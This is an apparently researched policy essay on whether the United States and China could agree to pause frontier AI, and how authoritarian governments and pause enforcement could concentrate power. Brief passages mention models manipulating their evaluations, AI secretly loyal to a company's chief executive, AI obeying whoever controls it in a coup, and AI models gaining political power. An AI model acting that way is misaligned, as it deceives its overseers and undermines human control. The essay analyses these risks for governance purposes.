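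China also has to believe that the United States would carry out the threat. During 2025, the Trump administration held back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the trade truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that a threat to trade was a bluff. But the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi met Trump anyway. A threat limited to chips is therefore fairly credible, more so than a threat to trade in general, which would become weaker still if the two presidents completed their planned tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction.

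### Wagman's warning signs

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the two governments agree in advance on when to brake AI development rather than negotiate over its speed. She argues that they don't need to share views on privacy, censorship or military use, because neither would benefit from losing control of an AI that can copy itself, build its own successors or help someone make a biological weapon.

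Her pact would list early warning signs, such as:

- fast growth in the share of AI research that AI does on its own;
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations;
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities;
- unusual jumps in the use of compute;
- development methods that make it harder for people to see what autonomous systems are doing.

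If these signs showed a dangerous ability developing faster than the safeguards against it, specified kinds of development would slow or stop before anyone reached that ability. Wagman accepts that verification will never be perfect, but she wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement is the rational choice.

An agreement to slow or pause development only if the danger proves serious should be easier to sign than an immediate limit on its pace, because neither side gives anything up on the first day and each can hope it will never have to act. It also suits governments that don't think the danger is great, since they would be promising to act only if they turned out to be wrong.

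However, the two countries' unequal positions would become a problem again once warning signs triggered a pause. American companies would probably show those signs first. If only the country that showed them had to stop, China could continue for about eight months and draw level. If a warning in one country stopped both, China would have to halt while eight months behind because of something an American company had done. The negotiators would have to choose one of these rules or a compromise, and they would face the same disagreement they had avoided by not discussing speed. But they wouldn't know for certain who would be ahead when the pause began, which might make both more willing to accept a fair rule.

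The other difficulty is agreeing on how much AI research done by AI should count as a warning sign. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI already does enough research there to meet a strict definition. American negotiators would want a threshold above that level, and the threshold they wanted would rise with each month of talks.

### Pausing first, or keeping up the pressure

The AI Futures Project's plan for the United States to pause first and negotiate afterwards addresses a real Chinese suspicion. China's foreign ministry can dismiss an American call to slow down as a trick to preserve American supremacy, but it would be hard to say the same of a pause that was shrinking the American lead.

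An American pause would also give China a reason to delay. In the table, if a long pause lowered the American chance of coming first without a deal from 80% to 60%, the range of terms both sides could accept would move from 75–83% to 56–64%. China would get much better terms just by prolonging the talks, unless the United States set a public deadline for restarting. A short pause with a fixed end might therefore work as a signal, but an open-ended one would mostly reward delay.

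Amodei wants the opposite sequence, in which the United States keeps its export controls while it talks. If the controls raised the American chance to 90%, they would shift the acceptable terms in America's favour. The United States could also offer to relax them in return for a verified slowdown. But Amodei wants the controls to keep the American lead, so it is unclear whether he would trade them away. His plan comes closest to asking China to accept second place, and some analysts quoted by The News International already regard the controls as pacing that the United States imposes on China alone. He argues that each side would lose little from a mutual slowdown, but the country that is ahead would find that more reassuring than the one behind.

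### What the two governments might manage

*Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, ten days before the Washington summit, advised readers not to rely on the two leaders for a slowdown, but not to "count them out either". Events since then fit both parts of that advice. Trump and Xi have refused to slow development, but in two months they went from having signed nothing to having an incident channel, a regular dialogue and at least some talk of guardrails.

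Recursive self-improvement looks like the most promising subject for the next step. China's framework, Amodei's proposals and Wagman's list all include it, and Gao would restrict systems that rewrite their own goals. The two governments could begin by telling each other how they measure AI's share of research, and could also promise to report sudden jumps through the incident channel. Neither would have to slow down, so who was ahead would not be an issue. They would also agree on the measurements that a pact like Wagman's needs.

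A limit on frontier development seems unlikely until at least one of the two governments becomes much more worried. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their tariff truce will probably take up more of that meeting than AI, and Bessent says he is approaching it with "a very realistic point of view".

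## How authoritarian governments could shape the terms

If Trump and Xi agreed on a limit on frontier AI, an authoritarian government would have helped write it. Some critics worry about this more than about cheating, because a treaty meant to stop superintelligence might also give such governments more control over their own citizens, or influence over how people elsewhere use AI. Recent negotiations on cybercrime and AI suggest that authoritarian governments seldom get all the wording they ask for. They have a better chance of getting what they want afterwards, when officials settle the procedures and each government decides how to apply the rules at home.

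### Where the openings are

First, authoritarian governments could demand concessions in exchange for joining a pause. A pause without China would probably fail, so China could ask for things unrelated to AI safety, such as lower tariffs or silence about its human rights record. Stalin did something similar at Yalta in 1945, when the United States and Britain wanted the Soviet Union to join the new United Nations. He obtained separate seats for Soviet Ukraine and Belarus, which gave him three votes in the General Assembly.

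China's bargaining power has a limit, because China would also suffer if the talks failed. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it rushes ahead alone, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither does. A government that believed these numbers would want the deal without any extra reward, because rushing ahead alone would add 40 percentage points of risk. But a government that thought the danger was small, or pretended to, could hold out for more.

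A government could also stretch the meaning of "safety". Chinese rules in force since 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and treat calls to overthrow the state as a safety problem. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) points out that "human control" of AI in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. Trump and Xi could therefore both sign a commitment to keep AI under human control and mean different things by it. If a treaty required governments to make models "safe" without defining the word, China could present censorship as compliance.

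Authoritarian governments are also likely to ask for an exemption for military and state projects. Such an exemption could defeat the whole pause, since governments are best able to hide a large project. Democracies want this exemption too. The European Union's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

Governments can also influence inspectors. In 2016 Meng Hongwei, a Chinese vice-minister of public security, became president of Interpol, the international police organisation. Two years later he disappeared on a trip home, Interpol received his resignation, and a Chinese court eventually jailed him for bribery. The presidency is largely ceremonial, so he probably couldn't have steered many investigations, but his case might make an inspector with family in Beijing afraid to anger the Chinese government. A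 host government can also turn inspectors away. In 2023 Iran barred several of the UN nuclear agency's most experienced inspectors, as its agreement with the agency allowed.

Finally, a ban on research would give a government a new reason to punish people. MIRI's draft treaty would stop countries from teaching or publishing prohibited methods. A government could use such a ban against a scientist who revealed that a state laboratory was breaking the pause. The government might also restrict ordinary people's access to existing models and tell them that the treaty required it, although the draft does not.

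### What Russia asked for in the cybercrime convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime is a good test of these fears, because Russia started the process in 2019 and many democracies distrusted it from the start. Russia wanted the treaty to cover "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. The final treaty covers hacking, fraud and a few other crimes, such as the online sexual abuse of children. Because Russia dislikes parts of the treaty, it plans to ratify with reservations, which are formal statements that a country will not be bound by particular clauses.

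Democracies also won some safeguards. Under Article 6, nothing in the convention permits a government to suppress human rights. In August 2024 Iran forced a vote on deleting that paragraph and lost 102 to 23, with Russia voting for deletion. Another clause lets a country refuse to help with an investigation if it has good reason to think the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions.

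In the cybercrime talks, the democracies had two advantages they would lack in talks with China about AI. They could outvote Russia and Iran, and they could walk away because they already had a cybercrime treaty of their own. That treaty, the Budapest Convention of 2001, had 82 parties by June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). An AI deal that needed China's consent could not be passed by outvoting China. But the United States would have the same veto, so China could not add anything to the text on its own.

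The UN cybercrime convention's weakest point is its rule on sharing evidence. Countries are supposed to help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Each country's law determines which crimes qualify. A government that jails its critics for five years can therefore ask another country for evidence against them, though that country may refuse. Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)* summarises the objection that governments could use the convention against security researchers, journalists, whistleblowers and dissidents. Critics in Gulf Today's *65 countries sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime* (2025) called the safeguards "weak". The same article quotes an expert who thinks even the most democratic countries need data they can't get through existing channels, which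 helps explain why so many of them signed.

By October 2026, 95 countries had signed the UN convention on cybercrime, according to a Russian prosecutor quoted in Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026). The signatories include Britain, Germany and North Korea. The research group Global Initiative noted that the United States did not sign at the ceremony in Hanoi but hasn't ruled out signing. Signing does not make a country a full party, and 40 countries must become full parties before the convention takes effect, according to UNODC, the UN office that supports it.

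The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists only three ratifications by the middle of 2026, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. All three rejected the clause that would let another country take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also opted out of three articles that it said contradicted Islamic law and its social values, and Vietnam declared that it would apply the convention according to its own law. If a pause agreement allowed similar exceptions, a country might accept the limit on training runs but reject the inspections.

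The argument about the convention has since moved to its procedures, and in January 2026 governments failed to agree on how far outside groups could take part in the meetings that will oversee it. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that some proposals would restrict references to the situation in particular countries. A similar rule at a meeting on an AI treaty might prevent a scientist who describes a forbidden training run from naming the government responsible.

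Russia may also get another chance to widen the list of crimes. The General Assembly has asked negotiators to draft a protocol, or supplementary treaty, that could add offences. Russia's foreign ministry says the talks will begin in Vienna in January 2027. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, calls the meeting another opening for Russia's "information control agenda". The democracies can vote against the additions again, but they will have to keep attending the talks and winning the votes, possibly for years after public attention has faded.

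Even a treaty with good terms would not make an unwilling government comply. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, quoted in Dawn's *More than 60 UN members sign cybercrime treaty opposed by rights groups*, pointed out that much of the world's cybercrime comes from Russia, which never needed a treaty to deal with criminals within its borders.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone further than Russia by founding its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). By 9 November 2026 it had 38 founding members, a ministry spokesman said. They include Russia, Iran and Belarus but also Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, according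 to the membership list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. India stayed out, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found no major Western democracy among the first signatories.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article. Its stated purposes are to make AI available to everyone, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, encourage cooperation and deal with AI's risks. Members would also coordinate their rules and technical standards. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, and China was the first to ratify.

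WAICO could not run a pause. It has a council and a secretariat but no inspectors. Its agreement covers only civilian AI, so a pause modelled on it would leave military laboratories free to continue.

Council members try to reach consensus and, if they fail, decide by two-thirds of those present and voting, so China has no formal veto. A quorum is two-thirds of the membership. If all 38 founding members ratified, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could carry a decision. China's influence would come from hosting the headquarters, its money and the training it offers. The agreement also allows contributions from companies, individuals and outside governments if the council approves, so the budget could come to depend on a few donors.

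CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) includes differing views on how much the organisation (WAICO) matters. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that an organisation that trains officials and sets standards gradually changes what governments regard as normal. He expects WAICO to promote "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state may control information on its own territory as it likes. Veronika Blablová thinks WAICO mostly repackages AI projects that China was already running with individual countries. She suspects that China's standards will spread more through its cheap models than through official documents.

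Before the signing, Arindrajit Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, expected China to use WAICO to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. He also noted that developing countries had not accepted China's vision wholesale. WAICO has 38 members, which weakens that observation a little, but a government may join for some of the roughly 5,000 training opportunities China has promised without wanting Chinese censorship. WAICO has hardly begun work, so for now Blablová's view fits the evidence better.

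WAICO could still affect a pause indirectly. Treaties often require countries to follow "recognised international standards" instead of spelling out every test. If an AI treaty did this, and WAICO had published a standard that counted political criticism as a safety risk, China could argue that the treaty had endorsed that standard.

### Why breaches are easier to expose in a democracy

Both sides would promise the same things, but outsiders would have a better chance of catching a democracy that broke its promise. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret AI project employs 500 people. In a country with a free press and legal protection for whistleblowers, each of them has a 0.2% chance of exposing it in any given year. The chance that at least one does so within a year is

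1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

An American president who ordered a secret breach of a pause would probably see it reported in the press, whereas China's leader might reasonably expect his to stay secret, because the people who knew about it would be more afraid to leak it. Suppose 500 people know about a breach, and each independently has a 0.2% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 63% within a year and 95% within three. If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.02%, those figures drop to about 10% and 26%.

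The handling of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, is a small example. According to Chatham House, Chinese agencies reportedly held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. Around the same time, leaders of Chinese laboratories told visitors from Asia Society that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. They may have been telling the truth, but outsiders had no good way to check.

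The difference is limited, since democracies can also hide large projects from the public. The Manhattan Project employed over 100,000 people and stayed out of the newspapers until 1945, although Soviet spies knew about it. The difference also applies more to breaches by governments than by companies. If Chinese leaders decided that the pause served their interests, they could probably restrain Chinese companies at least as effectively as American courts could restrain American ones.

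Physical evidence can reveal a violation without anyone having the courage to report it. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The Soviet government denied the breach for six years and then admitted it. A pause that relied mainly on counting chips would therefore be fairer to democracies than one that relied on whistleblowers, though it would not catch small experiments.

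### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Democratic governments can also use safety rules in ways that outsiders cannot check. In June 2026 Trump ordered a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

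The government seems to have been worried about a vulnerability in the models. Muhammad Amir's essay for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, mentions the vulnerability but doesn't give officials' reasoning. It reports that Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, and that Anthropic said people could already reproduce the same problem in rival systems. If Anthropic was right about rival systems, the order did little for safety and hurt only one company. But companies have an obvious motive to play down faults in their products, and officials may have known something they couldn't publish.

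As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without that information, companies can't tell what would trigger another withdrawal, and voters can't tell whether officials treat all companies alike. Whether or not politics played any part in June, a president with this much discretion could punish a company that had criticised him and call it a safety measure.

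The episode also shows that the American government can take a frontier model off the market almost immediately without a new law. Supporters of a pause might find that encouraging, but a pause would require using the same power for much longer than 19 days, under published rules about when to use it.

In 1998 the US Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse a short-notice inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention if it might threaten national security, although the convention gives host countries no such right. If China passed a similar law for inspections under an AI pause, American officials would call it cheating.

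The two political systems differ mostly in what happens after the government issues such an order. Anthropic disputed the order in public, journalists wrote about it, and the company had the models back within three weeks. A Chinese company would be much less likely to dispute an order in public. But public dispute and press coverage are weaker checks when officials keep the rules secret, and the American government would be in a better position to ask China to open its laboratories if it had published its own tests.

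### Cold War treaties and the effects of racing

Supporters of a treaty can point out that decades of arms control with the Soviet Union did not spread Soviet rule. The treaties limited missiles and launchers and did not cover newspapers or elections. Broader agreements could even put pressure on authoritarian governments. Soviet leaders accepted human rights commitments at Helsinki in 1975 in exchange for recognition of Europe's post-war borders. Soviet dissidents then formed a group to monitor those commitments. The government jailed many of them, but they could now cite an agreement it had signed.

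This reply is persuasive for a treaty that limits chips and training runs, because an inspector can count chips without knowing anything about a country's politics. It is less persuasive for rules about what models may say or what scientists may study. AI is also more useful than missiles for governing a country, because it can help officials read private messages and censor what people write.

Amir prefers rules that each country would benefit from keeping even if others broke them, such as requiring a human decision before any use of lethal force. An authoritarian government could not demand much in return for accepting a rule it already wanted. But rules like these would not slow frontier AI development, so they cannot replace a pause.

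An unrestrained race could also strengthen authoritarian governments. In January, Amodei wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", as Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* reports. He named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and concluded that democracies had to stay ahead. But a race produces better tools for surveillance and propaganda every year, and some of them soon become available to everyone. Any government can already download a powerful model such as Kimi K3 and adapt it. A pause would leave governments with today's tools but delay the next ones. One of Carlsmith's main worries about restraint is that it would cede ground to authoritarian regimes, but he still thinks governments should prepare to restrain AI. That seems reasonable, provided that the treaty's drafters take the worry seriously.

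### Clauses that would narrow the openings

Most of these openings come from vague or incomplete drafting, so negotiators could narrow them with fairly specific clauses.

| Opening | Clause |
|---|---|
| Concessions unrelated to AI | Governments publish every side agreement, and none of them may change the limits or the inspections |
| "Safety" as political control | The treaty defines what it forbids by computation, chips and a closed list of dangerous abilities, and states that it neither requires nor justifies limits on political speech |
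| Exemptions for military and state projects | The limits cover every chip cluster above the threshold, whoever owns it |
| Influence over inspectors | Each site has a mixed team, each country may reject only a few inspectors, and all members receive the findings at the same time |
| Punishment of researchers and limits on public access | The treaty lists the prohibited methods, protects people who report breaches or publish safety findings, leaves existing models legal, and lets countries refuse politically motivated requests for evidence or extradition |
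| Opting out, or adding new subjects later | The treaty allows no reservations, and any new subject needs a separate agreement that each country ratifies |
| Unchecked official discretion | Any order to withdraw a model comes with written reasons, an expiry date and a right of appeal to an independent body |

Some of these measures have precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, allows no reservations to its articles. A drawback of the closed list is that AI changes quickly, so the treaty's technical body would need to update it. Negotiators could allow updates on technical matters, such as a new training method, but give the body no power over the content of models' outputs.

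The right of appeal would be weakest in China, where people need it most, because the courts there answer to the Communist Party. An international panel could hear complaints about inspections, but it could hardly protect a Chinese scientist from arrest. The asylum that Scher suggests for whistleblowers would help only if the scientist managed to leave China.

China might accept more of the list than critics expect. It could keep censoring its own chatbots under its own laws, and the treaty would simply not endorse this. Both the Pentagon and the Chinese army would find it much harder to accept a treaty that covers military chips. If the American negotiators have to concede something, an empty sentence about "human control" would be better than an exemption for military data centres.

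## How enforcing a pause could concentrate power

Even a treaty without loopholes needs someone to enforce it. The enforcers would have to find hidden chips, decide who may use the rest and stop anyone who refused to comply. Critics of a pause fear that the enforcers could become a government that nobody can remove, or fall under the control of one. This is a serious objection to a pause lasting decades, but a much weaker one if the pause lasts only a few years, because inspectors could then concentrate on chip factories and large data centres.

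### How monitoring could spread

Enforcing a pause could concentrate power even if everyone involved starts with good intentions. Governments might begin by inspecting a few hundred large data centres. But each year, better algorithms and cheaper chips would put dangerous training within reach of more people, so inspectors would have to watch more of them to give the same assurance.

The table shows what the chips for a dangerous training run would cost in later years if they cost $1 billion today. Algorithms improve threefold a year, the estimate cited earlier, or 1.3-fold a year under a research ban. The computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, unless governments also freeze chip design.

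| Rules | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits on research or chip design | $1 million | $1,000 | Less than a cent |
| Research ban | $67 million | $4.5 million | $21,000 |
| Research ban and frozen chip design | $270 million | $73 million | $5 million |

The table shows why the length of a pause matters, even though no trend is likely to continue so smoothly for twenty years and the last figure in the first row is absurd. When a dangerous run costs $1 billion, inspectors need to watch a few dozen companies and governments. At $1 million they also have to watch universities and thousands of businesses, and at $1,000 almost anyone with a computer. A research ban keeps the cost up, but enforcing it means watching what scientists study and publish. A long pause therefore has to intrude on people's computers, their research or both.

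If hospitals, businesses and armies depend on AI, officials who can refuse them chips would also have power over all of them. Anyone who took over the enforcement body could use its monitoring records to identify opponents and cut off their computing power. If every country's chips depended on the same body, no outside government would be well placed to help those opponents.

In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, dsj, who played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, argues that such measures could lead to a society worse than no future at all, because it might combine vast suffering with a permanent loss of liberty. He thinks strict controls are especially dangerous while democracies are weakening, since politicians are then more likely to abuse such controls. He does support some export controls and identity checks on chip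 buyers.

### Whether nuclear controls are a good precedent

Supporters of a pause can reply that governments control nuclear material without a police state. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies safeguards in more than 180 countries with a few hundred inspectors and no army.

The post's answer is that uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the fuel and ignore everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses. dsj spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

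He is right about the difference, but it matters mainly when inspectors need to know what chips are computing. They can count the chips in a data centre and limit the connections between them without reading any customer's data. As long as dangerous training takes thousands of chips, inspectors have no reason to examine home computers.

Governments are more likely to keep this advantage if they act early. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that measures taken now would cost relatively little and preserve the option of restraining AI later. Governments may lose that option if untracked chips spread widely. They may also lose it if a company builds a catastrophically dangerous model, because nobody could verify that every copy had been deleted. Barnett wants governments to be cautious because they may not recognise the point of no return when they reach it.

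Protecting liberty is also a reason to track chips early, since a register of new chips is far less intrusive than searching homes and offices later. But a future government with worse intentions would inherit it, so the register's designers should record as little as they can.

### Belrose's estimate of 30 to 40%

Belrose gives the most specific estimate of the danger. Her 2023 essay against a pause warned of permanent tyranny but left the argument to others. In the discussion that followed, she put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30 to 40% if efforts to impose a global pause succeeded, which she did not expect. Most of the danger in her estimate comes from global governance, which she thought a successful pause would very likely need, though she allowed that an ordinary treaty might be enough.

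She put the risk of catastrophe from a failure of alignment at only 1 to 2%. For her, a working pause would therefore remove a small danger and create a much larger one. Someone more worried about alignment could accept her estimate of tyranny and still want a pause. Let *R* be the number of percentage points by which a pause reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe, *T* the number by which it increases the risk of permanent tyranny, and *b* how bad tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe. The pause is worthwhile if

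*R* > *b* × *T*.

On her figures, *R* is at most 2 and *T* is about 35, so the pause is a mistake unless tyranny would be less than a seventeenth as bad as the catastrophe. If a pause instead cut the risk of catastrophe from 60% to 15%, *R* would be 45, and the pause would be worthwhile even if the two outcomes were equally bad. *T* should include only the risk of tyranny that the pause adds, so if a race had a 20% chance of ending in tyranny anyway, *T* would be 15.

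Belrose called her estimate a ballpark figure and gave no calculation for it. The estimate seems plausible for a new world authority with its own army and control over chip production, but much too high for a treaty under which several countries inspect each other's data centres.

Belrose's two objections, that a global pause would probably fail and that it would be dangerous if it worked, are compatible. But they don't address a treaty that limits large data centres for three or four years and then lapses. Such a treaty could help safety research without creating an authority powerful enough to rule anyone. She supports narrower regulation based on tests for dangerous capabilities, and finds a general slowdown more reasonable than a moratorium.

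### Caplan on why tyrannies end

A tyranny would have to last a very long time to be as bad as extinction. Caplan (2008) considers why earlier tyrannies did not last in *The totalitarian threat*. Hitler's government fell to foreign armies after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Mao's death allowed Deng Xiaoping to let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives.

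Caplan, an economist, concludes that a totalitarian state lasts only if each leader's successor is equally committed. It could isolate future leaders from the outside world to keep them committed, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate everyone with little downside. In highlights of the chapter on Econlib (2005), he called movement towards world government the great political danger and "anything that helps solve the problem of succession" the great technological danger. AI might be such a technology, because a model trained to carry out a dictator's wishes would not grow old or stop following them.

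Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He also warned that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could become the excuse for creating such a government. This warning would apply to a pause that led to a single world authority, but much less to one in which the United States and China inspected each other, because they would remain independent rivals that still had to keep up with each other.

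The overview *Stable totalitarianism* considers the danger less pressing than some others because several unlikely things would have to happen. A regime would have to dominate a large part of the world and then entrench itself. One rough calculation assumes a 10% chance that some AI system gives its owner a decisive advantage, a 3% chance that the first state to have it is or becomes totalitarian, and a 1% chance that this state uses it to rule forever. Multiplying these gives odds of about 1 in 30,000. Enforcing a pause could change these odds greatly. If it raised the second chance to 30% and the third to 10%, the odds would be about 1 in 330.

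### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith supports restraint, but one of his main worries about it is that it could concentrate power. He works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself. His case for restraint begins with situations in which people would survive only if developers slowed down a lot. He argues that anyone who accepts that these situations are realistic but rules out slowing down is in effect planning to die in them.

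He accepts that delay does harm. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if a safe superintelligence removed both dangers at once, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a reduction of that size would be easy to achieve for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

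He also thinks people often underestimate the chances of cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. AI may be closer to a stag hunt, in which a hunter should help catch the stag if the others will, but chase a hare alone if they won't. Given the extinction risks in his earlier example, each country should match its rival, whether the rival is rushing or waiting. A government that assumes its rival will cheat can therefore help cause the race it fears. This reasoning holds only if both governments believe in the danger.

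Carlsmith considers a lack of political will the first obstacle, but thinks political will could grow quickly as AI affects more people's lives. He worries more about algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved at slightly less than the threefold yearly rate cited earlier, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half years. A pause would probably slow this progress, but AI models that do research could speed it up.

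He thinks a government can enforce a research ban at home fairly well, as governments already do with some weapons research. But to be confident that nobody anywhere was breaking it, governments would need a surveillance system he calls "extremely scary in itself". He therefore expects limits on compute to work for at least a few years, which would be the most valuable for alignment research, but doubts that a pause could last decades.

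### Why allowing safety research can centralise development

A complete ban on AI research would be simpler to enforce, but it would stop much of the work a pause is meant to allow. Carlsmith wants researchers to keep studying real AI models, and governments to approve more capable models when developers can show those models are safe.

Within one country, enforcing a pause need not put AI under central control. A company would explain to a regulator why its next model was safe, and the regulator would approve or reject it without telling competitors how it worked. The US Federal Aviation Administration already certifies airliners without building them.

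Rival countries would struggle to find a regulator that they both trust. To prove that its next model was safe, an American company might have to reveal how it trained the model. If some of the regulator's staff were Chinese, American officials would assume that China would soon have the method too. A secret Chinese project could then use it to catch up, and the pause would have to end sooner. Chinese officials would have the same fear about American staff.

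Governments could respond by sharing all their methods, perhaps in one joint project, but the leading country would lose much of its advantage. They could ban the research, but they would lose most of its benefits. Or one country could become powerful enough to impose limits on the others while approving its own work. With a joint project or a dominant country, the people who decide what AI anyone may build would also control the most capable AI. Carlsmith is particularly worried about a country that enforces a pause through AI-powered military dominance, even if that country is a democracy.

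Plan A avoids a central regulator through open research and national regulation. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see all use of compute but barely covers how they would make decisions. This omission is serious because if the treaty doesn't settle who may raise the limits, the most powerful member will probably decide.

### How a race could concentrate power

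Tyranny would remain a danger without a pause. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in a democracy. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed the help of many people, who could refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems that did the work of soldiers and officials might obey whoever controlled them.

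The person in control might not be the one officially in charge. A company could sell the army a model trained to secretly serve the company's chief executive. Cotra points out that total research transparency would make such loyalties much harder to build into a model.

Kokotajlo expects a race to leave a few chief executives, or perhaps one president, in control of the most capable AI. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he fears that one to three companies could take over most jobs while choosing their models' values in private. Slightly biased chatbots might swing elections without anyone noticing, and governments would have less reason to care about citizens whose work they no longer needed.

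Some critics of a pause would accept a great concentration of power. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* recounts a conversation with antra of Anima Labs that made a supporter of a pause more wary of one. Antra reasonably expected professional politicians to exploit public fear and turn careful proposals into bad laws. But antra hoped that benevolent AI models, alone or with human partners, would quickly gain enough political power to improve government decisions. This would depend on Anthropic or OpenAI having made the models benevolent. If the models weren't benevolent, people might have no way to remove them from power.

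The table compares a race with two kinds of pause.

| | Race to superintelligence | Pause with several inspecting countries | Pause enforced by one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds power | A few executives or one head of government | Several governments | The enforcing government |
| What limits their power | Courts, voters and rivals, until AI can overpower them | Other governments, and staff who can refuse orders | Its own courts and voters, if they are independent |
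| Whether others can undo it | Perhaps not, once AI replaces soldiers and officials | Yes, a major country can leave | Only if other countries remain strong enough to resist |

A pause in which several countries carry out inspections looks safest on all three counts, mainly because governments that comply with it have no superintelligence to rule with and still depend on soldiers, engineers and officials. The worst arrangement would be one in which a government stopped everyone else's development and secretly continued its own, since it would have both the power to enforce the pause and the most capable AI.

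Power could still become more concentrated during a pause. Carlsmith notes that time seldom undoes technical research, but it can easily make the distribution of power worse. A government might use the years to weaken its courts or gain control of the inspectors. He also thinks countries could instead use the time to strengthen their checks and balances before more capable AI arrives.

### Safeguards against abuse

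Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, setting expiry dates and requiring transparency. How well dividing oversight works depends on how many bodies must agree. If chips needed a current licence to work, as in the hardware controls described earlier, issuing the licence code could require secret keys held by different bodies. Suppose each body has a 10% chance, independently of the others, of falling under a would-be dictator's control during the pause. If only one body issued licences, the dictator would have a 10% chance of controlling them. If five bodies held keys and any three could issue a code, that chance would be about 0.9%.

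Requiring all five bodies to agree would make it even harder for a dictator to issue codes. But any one body could then shut down the world's chips by refusing, and there is a 41% chance that the dictator would control at least one. A majority rule is therefore safer. The calculation assumes that the capture of one body doesn't affect the chance of capturing another. But a great power that captured one might capture several, so the bodies should be in countries that don't depend on the same government.

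Limits on data collection are easiest to keep while inspectors only need to count chips. They could record who owns each large cluster, where it is and how much electricity it uses, and leave customers' conversations private, as Plan A would. If dangerous training becomes possible on small machines, these limits will be harder to keep, because governments would have to choose between a weaker pause and much wider surveillance. The treaty should therefore require their legislatures to approve any extension of monitoring instead of letting inspectors decide.

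Expiry dates help only if legislatures are willing to let powers lapse. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An AI treaty could make renewal harder by requiring a vote in each major member country. The most intrusive powers should also expire separately from the limits on training, so that nobody can defend them by claiming that the pause would end without them.

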